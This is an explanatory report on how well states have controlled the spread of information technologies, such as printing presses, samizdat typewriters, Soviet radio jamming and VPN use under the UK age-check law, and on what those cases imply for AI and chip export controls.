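# How Well States Have Controlled the Spread of Information Technologies, and What It Implies for AI

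## What counts as success in controlling an information technology?

Governments often restrict who may make, sell, receive or use an information technology. European rulers licensed printing presses, the Soviet Union jammed foreign radio, China filters the internet, and the United States for many years required a licence to export strong encryption, which keeps messages secret. Since October 2022 the United States has also tightened its controls on advanced computer chips bound for China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how it extended controls to AI models in 2026, when a government letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

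Few controls completely stop a technology from spreading through a population or from country to country, which economists call diffusion. Most delay diffusion, reduce it or make it more expensive, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether that was worthwhile. Export controls on AI chips are recent and closely watched, yet the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists "What do successful export controls need to accomplish?" as an open question.

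### Two aims

Some controls keep content from a state's own public. Others keep a capability from foreigners. The two need different yardsticks.

A censor who jams a radio station cares about reach, the share of a population that receives a broadcast or uses a technology in a given period, such as a week. The censor may be satisfied even if one adult in twenty still hears the station.

An export control that stops nineteen in twenty users can still fail, because the one it misses may be someone it was meant to stop. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee report on the US encryption rules, described the ultimate goal as keeping strong cryptography from the potential targets of American eavesdropping. Major powers already built their own, which US licensing could not prevent, so the rules could reduce average use abroad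 and still miss some important targets.

For capabilities, the more useful measure is often delay, meaning how long a control postpones a given level of use or capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, rates controls by the months they add before a follower catches up with a leader. In its main example, the follower needs 12 months. Halving the rate at which the leader's advances diffuse to the follower extends that only to 14.9 months, because the follower also does its own research. These figures come from the model's assumptions and have not been measured, but they illustrate why halving the flow does not by itself establish that a control has succeeded.

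### Where a state can intervene

A control point is a place where a state can step in between a technology and its user. There are six main ones:

- Making: a ruler allows only licensed printers to own a press.
- Import or export: a software company needs a government licence before it ships an encryption product abroad.
- Transmission: a jamming station broadcasts noise on a foreign station's frequency.
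- The receiving device: police take satellite dishes off roofs.
- The intermediary: a regulator orders an app store to remove a VPN (virtual private network), a service that relays a user's traffic so that the network cannot see its real destination.
- The user: a court fines someone for using one.

In *Internet Points of Control*, Zittrain (2003) divided the path of data into the source, the source's internet provider, the "cloud" of networks in the middle, the recipient's provider and the recipient. He argued that much of a control's strength or weakness depends on where on that path it is applied. The source is the natural target, because whoever runs a server can stop sending the material and usually bears the clearest legal responsibility. But when the sources are a great many private individuals, most of them will carry on until someone threatens them personally. Pennsylvania therefore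 tried the recipient's end, with a law that required internet providers to block illegal pornography for their customers or face criminal liability.

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) gives an engineering view of where censorship works. A filter at a country's international gateways works best on traffic that crosses the border and cannot inspect traffic between users inside the country. Censors often work through internet providers because they are easy to identify and clearly within the state's power. Software that a state requires on personal devices scales badly and is easy to circumvent, unless it comes preinstalled and is hard to remove.

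Most of these measures work indirectly. *Control point analysis* notes that governments seldom run the network themselves, and instead use laws and purchases to influence the companies and other organizations that do. A control is therefore limited by the state's influence over those organizations, which is much stronger when there are five of them at home than when there are thousands abroad.

### Three ways to bend an adoption curve

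The standard tool for describing diffusion comes from the study of American corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, wanted to explain why farmers in some states had taken up hybrid seed so much earlier and more completely than others. Nearly everywhere the share of land under hybrids followed an S-shape, as Griliches (1960) later described it: slow growth at first, the fastest growth near the midpoint, then slow growth again towards a final level. A logistic function draws that shape:

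A(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - m)))

Here A(t) is the share of the population that uses the technology in year t. K is the ceiling, the level at which use settles. The midpoint m is the year in which use reaches half of K, and r is the rate of spread. Rearranging the formula gives A / (K - A) = e^(r(t - m)). The left side is the ratio of people who have adopted to those who eventually will but haven't yet, and it grows by a factor of e^r every year. Its logarithm is a straight line in time, which makes the curve easy to fit. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports that the fits for corn were very close in all 132 districts Griliches studied.

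A control can move m to a later year (delay), lower r (slowing) or lower K (lasting suppression).

Suppressing, slowing and delaying a technology can be compared using a hypothetical one with K = 80%, r = 0.6 a year and a midpoint at year 8. That midpoint is plausible. In a 1961 study of twelve industrial innovations that Stokey summarises, half the firms had adopted after 7.8 years on average, though the range was 0.9 to 15 years. We can compare three controls on this technology: one that delays all adoption by three years, one that halves r, and one that holds the ceiling K at 30%.

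| Year | No control | Three-year delay | Rate halved | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 8 | 40% | 11% | 7% | 15% |
| 11 | 69% | 40% | 15% | 26% |
| 14 | 78% | 69% | 28% | 29% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 61% | 30% |

(One wrinkle in the "rate halved" column. Lowering r while m stays put would swing the curve around its midpoint and raise use in the early years, which is not what anyone means by slowing. The column instead starts from the same use in year 0 as the uncontrolled curve, about 0.7%, and that pushes the midpoint out to year 16.)

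How successful a delay appears depends on when it is measured. An official who reports in year 8 finds 11% use where there would have been 40% without the control, a cut of nearly three-quarters. A historian who looks at year 20 finds 79.6% against 79.9% and concludes, from equally accurate figures, that the control did nothing.

People also never make up the lost use. For a pure delay, the area between the two curves equals the ceiling times the delay, here 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 years of use per person in the population. Whether a delay counts as success depends on what the state wanted the time for. It may be all a government needed if the aim was to get through a war or to repair its own systems before an attacker had the same tools, but not if the aim was to keep its public from ever hearing the BBC.

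The year-8 row can also mislead. All three controls look good at that point, and the ceiling looks like the worst of them, but by year 20 it is the best by a wide margin. Early figures can show that a curve has changed, but they are poor at showing which of the three kinds of change occurred.

Griliches found that the date hybrid corn reached a district depended largely on the suppliers, while the rate and ceiling of adoption depended on the farmers and how much they stood to gain. If the same holds for information technologies, controls on sellers should mostly delay adoption, and lasting suppression requires changing what users want or what they must pay. That is a fairly big assumption, because hybrid seed was legal and Stokey's survey leaves out consumer goods on the grounds that other factors explain their spread.

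The curve also doesn't explain why a technology spreads. Griliches was "not entirely happy" with a formula in which time itself seems to cause the spread, and tried an alternative driven by profitability. Real controls change from year to year, as do the price and quality of the technology they restrict. Some controls may even speed up the progress they are meant to slow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary which argued that US chip controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to get more out of less computing power.

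### Cost and information

A control can serve its purpose even if many people get around it. One way is to add friction, which is extra trouble that discourages access without preventing it. The Berkman Center's *Evolving Landscape of Internet Control* examined why so few people in heavily censored countries used tools to reach blocked sites, given how much politics had moved online. Part of its explanation was that every tool made users give up some speed, security or ease of use. A censor can tolerate such tools if they are inconvenient enough.

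A count of current users does not distinguish people who have no interest in the blocked material from people who would use it if the state lifted the control. The second group's unmet demand is called latent demand. A state that faces mostly indifference is in a much safer position than one that faces a large latent demand.

The other benefit of controls is the information they give the government. According to the National Research Council, the encryption rules were meant to delay the spread of strong cryptography and also to let the government monitor and influence the industry. American firms had to apply for permission to export such products, which let officials learn in detail what each product did. The outcomes of those reviews also shaped which products reached the world market. A licensing system that refused almost nobody could still have been worth running for the information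 it provided, a benefit that would not appear in data on how quickly the technology spread.

### Why the evidence is weak

Stokey says that good data on diffusion are scarce even for ordinary technologies, and that for many there are none. The data are worse for forbidden technologies, because their users have reasons to hide.

Western radio in the Soviet Union is the classic case. Pollsters could not work there, so researchers attached to Radio Liberty, a US-funded station, interviewed Soviet travellers abroad. Parta's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* describes more than 50,000 such interviews between 1972 and 1990. The travellers were more male, urban and educated than the population. A computer model from MIT could correct for that, but not for the Soviet authorities' screening of travellers for loyalty, which may have made them less willing to admit to listening.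 About a quarter were Communist Party members, against 9% of adults, according to Parta's *SAAOR Survey Methodology*. Many travellers were so wary that for years the interviewers kept the questionnaire out of sight, chatted about the media in general, and filled in the form afterwards.

By these estimates, Radio Liberty's weekly reach fell from 9% in 1973–74 to 4% in 1977–78. Probably nobody can say whether this was a success for the censors, because Parta trusts the series for trends only from the late 1970s, when the methods had improved. The estimates of the overall level have better support than most measures of forbidden behaviour. Parta shows that the travellers' answers implied a level close to that in an internal Soviet study from around 1980, which put weekly listening to Western radio at roughly a quarter.

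Studies still usually rely on skewed samples. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) draws on a survey of over 1,600 Chinese internet users, which a trusted organisation in the circumvention community posted for the researchers. The survey is informative about what people who circumvent the firewall use and pay, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because all the respondents already do so. Skewed samples can be very misleading about how common circumvention is. In the Berkman Center's *International Bloggers and Internet Control*, a survey of politically minded bloggers in late 2010, 79% of those in heavily filtering countries used circumvention tools at least occasionally. The Center estimated that at most 3% of all internet users in countries with substantial filtering did so once a month or more.

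Companies that sell circumvention tools also publish figures on demand for them. On 25 July 2025 the United Kingdom began to require strict age checks on pornography and other material harmful to children, and many people turned to VPNs. UKTN's *Proton VPN reports surge in UK users after OSA* (2025) quoted the VPN provider Proton's claim of a "1,400% hourly increase in signups over the baseline" but gave no figure for the baseline. If the baseline was ten signups an hour, the increase would bring it to 150. Windows Central's *VPN demand erupts in UK* reported a larger figure from the firm vpnMentor, a 6,430% peak in "demand" that lasted nearly two hours.

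The regulator's series shows a much smaller rise. The Independent reports that Ofcom put daily users of VPN apps at about 650,000 before the rule, over 1.4 million at the mid-August peak and 900,000 by November. That is a lasting rise of about 40%. But Ofcom doesn't observe VPN users either. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) names its source as Apptopia, an American firm that models usage from several kinds of data, and withholds details of the method as commercially sensitive.

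Another popular measure of VPN adoption is app downloads divided by population, which gave the UK a rate of 24% for 2024. TechRadar's *VPN usage is exploding in the UK* acknowledges the measure's flaws: one person may download several apps, some people don't use mobile apps at all, and customers may not live in their app store's region.

These counts also don't show who the new users were. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, notes that the spike could have come from children or from adults who disliked the checks. The researchers asked 2,299 children directly, and 26% said they had used a VPN at some point. Among those who had used one in the previous three months, 22% had a parent who knew of no VPN in the household, so asking parents would have produced a lower figure. Assessments of the law also depend on when they are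 made. In July 2025 the trade site MediaCat UK thought the law would probably set off mass adoption of privacy tools, but a few months later its article *No signs Online Safety Act fuelling dark traffic* judged that forecast too pessimistic.

Even with better counting, nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, and this is the hardest problem. In the 1990s, defenders of the US encryption rules pointed out that few people abroad encrypted anything. A National Research Council committee agreed, but noted that few Americans did either, even though they needed no export licence. Indifference and the rules had probably both played a part, and the committee could not separate their effects.

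Comparisons with other countries help somewhat. When Italy cut off ChatGPT in spring 2023, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) tracked daily Google searches for VPNs and the number of people using the anonymity network Tor across 25 EU countries, using the others to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. This method suits a sudden measure in one country, with data from the weeks before and after. It is far harder to apply to a firewall that has been in place for decades.

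## Did states control printing presses, typewriters and copiers?

Since the fifteenth century, rulers have tried to control the machines that copy text. Many of those controls ended long ago, so historians can study what happened afterwards. If a control had held back a large demand for copying, copying should have increased sharply when the control ended.

### Ottoman printing

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and presses spread across Europe within a few decades. Jewish printers brought the technique to Istanbul before 1500. Yet Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* dates the city's first Turkish-Muslim printing house to 1727, when Ibrahim Müteferrika founded it with the support of Sultan Ahmed III.

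One explanation is that earlier sultans stood in the way. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, argue that they regulated the press heavily because it threatened their income. Religious authorities lent the sultan legitimacy, which made people readier to pay taxes. Printed books could weaken those authorities, and tax revenue would fall with them. In the model that Coşgel and colleagues use, the ruler's revenue is

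R(θ) = β₀ S₀ θ e^(γθ)

S₀ is the economy's output before the new technology arrives, and β₀ is the share of it that the ruler collects. θ measures how productive the permitted uses are, and θ = 1 means a total ban. γ is positive if the technology strengthens the ruler's legitimacy and negative if it weakens it.

When γ is negative, revenue peaks at θ = -1/γ. Suppose that unrestricted printing would double output, so that θ could rise to 2. A ruler with γ = -0.3 loses some legitimacy but still does best with a free press. At γ = -0.7, he allows some uses and forbids others, keeping θ at about 1.4. If γ is below -1, he bans the press outright, even though printing would have made the economy grow. Gunpowder strengthened the army that supported the sultan, and the Ottomans adopted it quickly.

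A motive to ban printing doesn't show that the Ottoman sultans did so. A Princeton newsletter (2009) repeats the older account, that imperial edicts of 1485 and 1515 forbade Muslims to print in Arabic script. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced that account to early modern Europe. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes Schwartz's conclusion that the available sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing".

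The Ottoman sultans may have banned only some kinds of printing. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, relays John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early report concerned only non-Muslims who printed in the language of their Muslim rulers. In 1588 Sultan Murad III also allowed imports of Arabic books from European presses, which suggests he did not object to print itself.

Few books were printed in the decades after 1727, which suggests that demand was weak. The sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, but Müteferrika's press produced only seventeen titles. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, writes that printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century. But the low output may also reflect limits on what could be printed. According to the thesis *Early Muslim Printing*, Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script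 until after 1800. Those were probably the books with the most buyers. It seems likely that religious printing was restricted, though a general ban looks doubtful. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay came from that restriction and how much from indifference, scribes' opposition or the difficulty of printing Arabic.

### The Catholic Index

The Catholic Church let printers keep their presses but banned them from printing certain books. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544, and Rome issued its own in 1559. Economists can measure the effect of these bans because library catalogues show what printers went on to publish.

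Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, matched 2,118 forbidden authors against a catalogue of about 710,000 editions from 1452 to 1650. For each index of forbidden books, they recorded whether each author was printed in each city within 500 km in each decade. They then compared changes for listed and unlisted authors, to exclude changes that affected the whole printing trade. The Paris index lowered a listed author's chance of being printed in a given city and decade by 1.5 percentage points.

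The relative size of that fall depends on the earlier chance, which differs between two versions of the study. The 2021 version gives 2.3%, which makes the fall about two-thirds. A 2023 draft by Becker and colleagues gives 6.6%, which makes the same fall only 23%.

The draft also separates cities inside the state that issued an index from those outside it. The table shows the draft's estimates as percentage falls for three indexes where listed and unlisted authors had followed similar trends beforehand. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded estimates.

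| Index | All cities within 500 km | Inside the issuing state | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | -23% | -32% | -20% |
| Louvain, 1546 | -21% | -69% | -15% |
| Venice, 1549 | -25% | -94% | -20% |

Presses in Venetian territory nearly stopped printing forbidden authors, while most printing of their work elsewhere in the region continued. Readers in Venice might still have obtained smuggled copies, but how often they did can't be measured by counting editions. The study found no clear effect in Portugal and a tiny one in Spain. The effect in Spain was probably so small because the Inquisition had been prosecuting printers there long before the first index, which left little forbidden printing to suppress.

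An index of banned books also needed someone to enforce it. Venice, one of Europe's largest printing centres, resisted papal pressure until 1547, when it had no allies and needed Rome's goodwill. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) compares Venetian firms that had printed books later listed on an index with firms less exposed to the censors. The first group's output fell by about 50% relative to the second, but only from 1559, twelve years after the city set up its own Inquisition.

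That 50% overstates what the censors suppressed. Comino and colleagues used German and Swiss printers as an outside comparison and found that about half of the gap was growth at the less exposed firms. The steepest decline was in non-religious books, especially literature in Italian and its dialects.

Censorship also kept some books from being written. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) studies members of Italian universities and academies. The median published Italian scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the figure for Britain and Ireland rose from 77 to 137. In the paper's model, printers choose between conformist and non-conformist books, depending partly on which earlier books are still available to learn from. Censoring 18% of non-conformist books was enough in the model to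 cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52% to 29% over about two centuries. Michelangelo Ricci, a competent Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics and became an authority on canon law.

They estimate that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. The gap in actual books would be larger than 43%. Half of the effect comes from talent moving to safe subjects. The number depends heavily on the model, but the direction fits other evidence. In *The unintended consequences of censorship*, Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022) report that German cities that defied the Index attracted more famous people than cities that complied.

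### English licensing

England controlled printing through the trade itself. In 1557 the Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, and gave its members a near-monopoly of printing. In return the guild policed the trade at little expense to the Crown, with powers to search premises and seize illegal books. Its officers had good reason to be diligent, because a secret press that printed sedition could also pirate members' almanacs.

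The Licensing Act of 1662 tightened the system by capping the number of master printers at twenty and confining printing to London, York and the two university towns. It also required every book to be approved by an official licenser and entered in the guild's register before publication. Presses were unusually easy for censors to control because there were few shops to watch and their owners wanted the rules kept.

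Even so, the system depended on the political authority behind it. In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced the earlier press rules, and control collapsed. The London bookseller George Thomason began collecting the pamphlets that followed, and by 1661 he had about 22,000 items. The end of enforcement doesn't fully explain the surge in pamphlets, because England was also sliding into civil war, which gave people far more to write about.

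Licensing came back, but lapsed for good in 1695 when the House of Commons declined to renew the Act. Drawing on arguments by the philosopher John Locke, the Commons objected to the guild's monopoly, to delays to imported books at the customs house, and to a ban on "offensive" books that never defined the word. It said little about free expression as a principle. The guild's privileges had made it willing to enforce licensing, but had also made it enemies.

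This time printing spread quickly. Within about ten years printers had set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury, Exeter and Norwich, and London had a daily newspaper. The government could still prosecute authors for seditious libel after publication, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers, but it never recovered the power to approve books in advance.

### Typewriters and photocopiers

By the twentieth century a copying machine could fit on a desk, and no guild could watch every office and flat. Soviet censors vetted what the official presses printed, so forbidden writing circulated as samizdat ("self-publishing"), mostly in typescript. A typist interleaved thin sheets with carbon paper, made several copies at once and passed them to friends, some of whom typed more. In one song, the dissident Alexander Galich said that the four copies an Erika, an East German typewriter, could make were enough.

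How far a typewritten text spread depended on how many of its readers retyped it. Suppose that each typing makes four copies and half of the recipients retype the text. The number of typings then doubles every round, and ten rounds yield about 4,000 copies. If only one recipient in five retypes it, the chain dies out after about 20 copies. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state could let people keep their typewriters and concentrate on frightening them out of retyping.

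Typewriter registration relied on people's fear of being traced. Typewriter keys wear and slip out of line in different ways, so an examiner can often match a page to a machine. Romania's Decree 98 of March 1983 required owners to register their typewriters with the police and submit a sample of the type, then a new one every year. The police could refuse permission to own one to anyone they considered a danger to public order. Private citizens could not own photocopiers. In the Soviet Union, institutions kept photocopiers behind locked doors, and staff needed permission to use them, until the authorities relaxed the rules in 1989.

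The Soviet Union probably reduced copying by locking up photocopiers. A photocopier could do in an afternoon what took a typist weeks, and Soviet samizdat was still mostly typed with carbon paper. In Poland, where underground publishers got hold of duplicating machines, the weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* printed tens of thousands of copies of an issue in the 1980s. But Poland also had Solidarity, a trade union with millions of members, so the machines were not the only difference between the two countries.

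Typewriter registration did much less to limit volume, since the owner of a registered machine could type as much as before. It mainly gave the police a list of suspects, which covered only the machines they knew about. Carmen Bugan's memoir *Burying the Typewriter* (2012) describes how her parents in Romania kept a second, secret typewriter for leaflets against the regime and hid it in the garden. Nobody has good counts of leaflets or typescripts from before and after the decree, so we can only guess how it affected people's willingness to type.

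The Soviet police mostly targeted people rather than machines. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, the best-known samizdat periodical, reported on political trials and prison camps from 1968. The KGB, the Soviet security service, stopped it for about a year and a half from late 1972 by arresting contributors and threatening more arrests if new issues appeared. It then resumed and lasted into the early 1980s. By that time many typescripts had also reached the West, and foreign radio stations were broadcasting them back to larger audiences than carbon copies could have reached.

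## Did jamming keep listeners from foreign radio?

The stations that read samizdat back to Soviet audiences broadcast mainly on shortwave, which can reach a country from transmitters thousands of kilometres away. The main ones were America's Voice of America (VOA) and Radio Liberty, Britain's BBC, and West Germany's Deutsche Welle. The Soviet Union began large-scale jamming in February 1948 and jammed one station or another for the next forty years. Several times it stopped jamming some of them and later resumed, so researchers can compare listening with and without jamming, which is rarely possible with censorship.

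### How a jammer drowns out a broadcast

A shortwave station transmits at 3 to 30 megahertz (MHz), or million cycles per second, and aims its signal at a low angle into the sky. About 100 to 400 km up, the signal meets the ionosphere, where sunlight has knocked electrons loose from atoms in the air. These free electrons bend the signal back to the ground hundreds or thousands of kilometres from the transmitter. This part of the signal is the sky wave. Another part, the ground wave, travels along the surface and fades within a few dozen kilometres.

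The ionosphere returns only waves below a certain frequency, and higher ones escape into space. The limit is roughly

f_max = f_c / cos φ

Here f_c is the highest frequency at which the ionosphere returns a wave sent straight up, and φ is the angle between the wave's path and the vertical where the wave meets the ionosphere. f_c is higher by day than at night. If φ is 70°, the limit is 14.6 MHz when f_c is 5 MHz and 8.8 MHz when f_c drops to 3 MHz at night.

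A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency as a broadcast. The broadcast still reaches the radio, but a radio tuned to 12 MHz reproduces whatever it receives at 12 MHz, so if the noise is much stronger than the programme, the listener hears noise. *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (Pleikys, 2006) describes the sounds that Soviet engineers used. The harshest was an electronic roar. From 1964 they also transmitted a distorted version of the domestic station Mayak, and from 1976 a tape that mixed the voices of a male and a female announcer, because it covered the same range of sound as a human voice.

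Local jammers used the ground wave and worked only within about 30 km. They needed just 1 to 20 kilowatts (kW), since noise from across town easily overpowers a signal from Munich. Long-distance jammers used the sky wave, with 50 to 500 kW, and covered areas 500 to 3,000 km away, so they could not be placed close to their targets. Poland therefore paid for jamming from Soviet territory, as The Economist's *Radio jamming eases* explained when that jamming ended.

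Sky-wave jammers also failed at certain hours. For example, an evening broadcast at 12 MHz from western Europe can reach Moscow because the sun is still up halfway along its path, where the ionosphere reflects frequencies up to 14.6 MHz. If a jammer in Siberia sends noise on the same frequency, the noise escapes into space, because it is already dark halfway along that path and the limit there is only 8.8 MHz. Western broadcasters used this effect, known as twilight immunity, for many years.

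The jamming network needed a large staff. Operators, mostly women, sat at listening posts a few kilometres from the transmitters, judged which stations were audible, and telephoned orders to tune a jammer to a given frequency. Lehtoranta's *Jamming, or deliberate interference against radio broadcasting stations* relays an estimate that the network had 2,500 to 3,000 transmitters and at least 5,000 staff in the 1980s.

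### City and countryside

In April 1959 the KGB spent a week checking how well jamming worked in 13 large cities, their suburbs, and 21 other towns. Its report, *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959), concluded that VOA was audible in most of the places checked. In the suburbs of Kiev, VOA's early-morning programme could be heard on eight frequencies and the BBC's on eleven. Most of the jamming failures it listed were in suburbs and smaller towns, although the BBC was also audible in Riga and Minsk. Jamming worked better against Radio Liberty, its main target, which was audible around Moscow on only one or two frequencies, for 10 to 30 minutes at a time.

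Reception in central Moscow was much worse. In the spring of 1954, American embassy reports covered 568 observations of Russian-language broadcasts there, and only 17 (3%) were intelligible. The CIA's *Foreign Radiobroadcasting Reception Potential in the USSR* (1954) also relays a defector's account that VOA reception was almost always poor in Tbilisi but quite clear 60 to 100 km outside the city.

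Even in Moscow, a patient listener could hear more than the 3% figure suggests, because VOA sent the same programme on many frequencies at once. If each frequency independently had a 3% chance of being clear, a listener who tried ten would find a clear one 26% of the time. With 35 frequencies, which VOA used for some programmes, the chance would be 66%. The chances were not really independent, since one jamming centre could attack several frequencies. But in four of 11 reports from Moscow on Russian-language programmes in late 1953, at least one frequency was clear. In 1980 VOA was using up to ten wavelengths, and Soviet listeners often found one or two audible, according to The Press' *Russian jamming fails to block radio* (1980).

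Soviet jamming always covered cities better than the countryside. *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming* (1986) lists 13 long-range centres, which covered about 30% of Soviet territory, and local jammers in 81 cities. The areas within 30 km of those cities made up only about 1% of the country's area but held a far larger share of its people. The memorandum estimates that 100 to 130 million people, out of roughly 280 million, lived within range of some jamming, and says the jamming's effectiveness varied.

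Sixteen of Ukraine's 25 provinces had no local jammers in 1982. In a report to the party, reproduced in the Lviv Center's *Ministry of Communications of the Ukrainian SSR on Jamming Foreign Radio Stations*, the republic's communications minister said that covering those provinces' capitals and the other large cities would take three times as many transmitters.

### Did jamming cost more than broadcasting?

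One transmitter in Munich could reach dozens of Soviet cities, but each city needed its own local jammer, and several jammers often worked on a single frequency. Jamming was therefore probably not cheaper than broadcasting. Western writers often claimed that it cost far more. AIB (2020), a broadcasters' association, calls that claim a "theory", which seems fair because the estimates differ so widely.

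In 1954 the CIA estimated that Soviet jamming cost about five times as much as all American broadcasts to the Soviet bloc. According to Popular Electronics' *Russian Jamming* (1959), Poland's government said after it stopped jamming that it had spent over a hundred dollars on jamming for every dollar VOA spent on Polish programmes. In 1980 the BBC estimated that jamming cost the Soviets $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* reported that British experts put the cost at $1.2 billion a year in 1987, more than all Western governments spent on the broadcasts.

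The largest ratios of jamming costs to broadcasting costs come from unequal comparisons. The BBC said that the Soviets spent more on jamming in a week than it spent on its Russian service in a year, a ratio of over fifty to one. But the Soviet figure covers jamming several stations in many languages, while the BBC figure covers one station's programmes in one language.

A rough calculation suggests that the BBC's figure of $155 million is more plausible than $1.2 billion. The network's total power in 1986 was about 40,000 kW. If it ran day and night, lost half its electricity as heat and paid 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its annual electricity bill would be about $35 million. Ten thousand staff at $10,000 each would add $100 million, bringing the total to about $135 million. The electricity price and salaries are guesses, and the total excludes the cost of building the transmitters.

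Jamming foreign radio also harmed a state's own public. Soviet jammers sometimes drowned out Soviet programmes, and in Lithuania they disturbed television sets and even record players. Jamming affected neighbouring countries too. A study in Helsinki in April 1988 found over a third of the main shortwave broadcasting bands unusable.

Money seems to have mattered more to the smaller allies. Hungary paid for jamming from Soviet soil, and its leaders decided to stop jamming VOA and the BBC in 1963, as Georgiev recounts in a history of Cold War radio. In Moscow, Ligachev and Chebrikov conceded that jamming the whole country effectively would take "considerable material resources". But they proposed to stop jamming VOA and the BBC in order to use the transmitters against Radio Liberty and other stations, not to save money, and the transmitters were reassigned in this way in 1987.

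### Control at the receiver

A state that can't jam a signal everywhere can also limit who owns a radio that picks it up. In 1953 the Soviet Union had about 11.4 million wired loudspeakers, which carried only the programme the authorities sent down the line, and 5.5 million independent receivers. Price was a major reason loudspeakers were more common. A loudspeaker cost 30 rubles, while the cheapest valve radio cost at least 180. The annual fee was 5 rubles for most loudspeakers and 36 for a home receiver.

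Many of the independent sets had no shortwave band. The CIA estimated one privately usable shortwave set for every 82 to 128 people. Most of these sets could not tune to the 17 and 21 MHz bands, where jamming was lighter, perhaps because so few people could receive them.

This barrier lasted only a few years. In July 1960, officials of the Communist Party's Central Committee counted up to 20 million radios that could receive foreign stations, about one for every eleven people. The committee's *Measures to Vigorously Counteract Hostile Radio Propaganda Directed at the Soviet Population* (1960) also describes a busy trade in converting radios. Disabled veterans and radio amateurs charged 250 rubles, roughly the 1954 price of a cheap new set, to add a shortwave band that picked up only foreign stations. Some approached customers inside GUM, the department store on Red Square.

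Minutes of the CC CPSU (1963) show that the party's leaders discussed limiting the production of shortwave sets. But the state itself used powerful shortwave transmitters to reach the Arctic and other remote regions, so it would have lost some of its own audience if it had stopped making the sets.

North Korea has gone much further. Its legal radios are fixed to state stations, and owners of other sets must hand them to officials, who disable the tuning and seal it. Inspectors check the seals in people's homes. Some listeners break the seal or buy an ordinary set smuggled from China, and some keep one radio to show inspectors and another to use at night. North Korea has also jammed stations such as Radio Free Asia, while jammers elsewhere now mostly target satellite signals.

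Surveys of people who have left North Korea suggest that fixed dials don't keep everyone from foreign radio. In *A Quiet Opening* (2012), Nat Kretchun and Jane Kim reported that roughly a quarter of some 250 refugees had listened to foreign radio while in the country, and nearly half had watched a foreign DVD. The share of all North Koreans who listen is probably lower, because most refugees come from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled radios are easiest to get, and people who listen to foreign radio may be more likely to leave.

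### What changed when jamming started and stopped

The best figures on Soviet audiences come from the interviews with Soviet travellers described earlier. Based on these interviews, the combined weekly reach of all Western stations was around 25% for most of the 1980s, whether or not the Soviet Union was jamming VOA and the BBC. *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) compares the figures with the dates when jamming started and stopped.

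| Change in jamming | What happened to listening | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| September 1973: stops for VOA and the BBC | BBC's weekly reach rises from 5% to 11%; VOA's falls from 23% to 19% | Interview methods were still changing |
| August 1980: resumes for both | 51% of listeners tune in less often; combined reach is back at its 1980 level by 1984 | Strikes in Poland, war in Afghanistan, a war scare in 1983 |
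| January and May 1987: stops for the BBC, then VOA | Combined reach recovers from 18.9% in 1986 to about 25% in 1989 | Censorship inside the country was easing |
| November 1988: stops for Radio Liberty | Its weekly reach rises from 10% to 16.8% by late 1989 | The upheavals of 1989 |

(One passage in Parta puts the resumption in 1981, when Poland declared martial law. That can't be right, because The Press reported on 6 September 1980 that it had begun on 20 August.)

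The 1973 row is of little use. Two stations stopped being jammed at the same time, but their audiences moved in opposite directions, probably because the early estimates were crude.

The 1980 evidence is better. About half of listeners said they tuned in less often than before August, and they also listened for shorter periods. But four years later, the number who listened at all in a given week had recovered. People seem to have kept listening despite worse reception, but heard less.

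That recovery may make jamming look weaker than it was, because the Soviet Union did not start and stop jamming at random. It resumed in 1980, when events in Poland and Afghanistan had made people keen to hear foreign news, and the fear of war in 1983 increased their interest again. Without jamming, the audience might have grown well above its 1980 level. The same problem affects 1987, because combined reach had already dropped from 25.6% in 1985 to 18.9% in 1986. Parta suggests that if Soviet leaders had seen similar figures, they might have thought it safe to stop jamming.

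The fall in 1986 came without any change in which stations were jammed. Parta links it to livelier Soviet newspapers and television. If that is right, it is a case of substitution, where a permitted product meets most of the demand for a forbidden one. In a 1987 survey, of the listeners who said that the new openness had changed their habits, 65% were listening more and only 15% less. That seems to contradict Parta's explanation, but the survey covered only people who were still listening, so it would have missed anyone who had given up.

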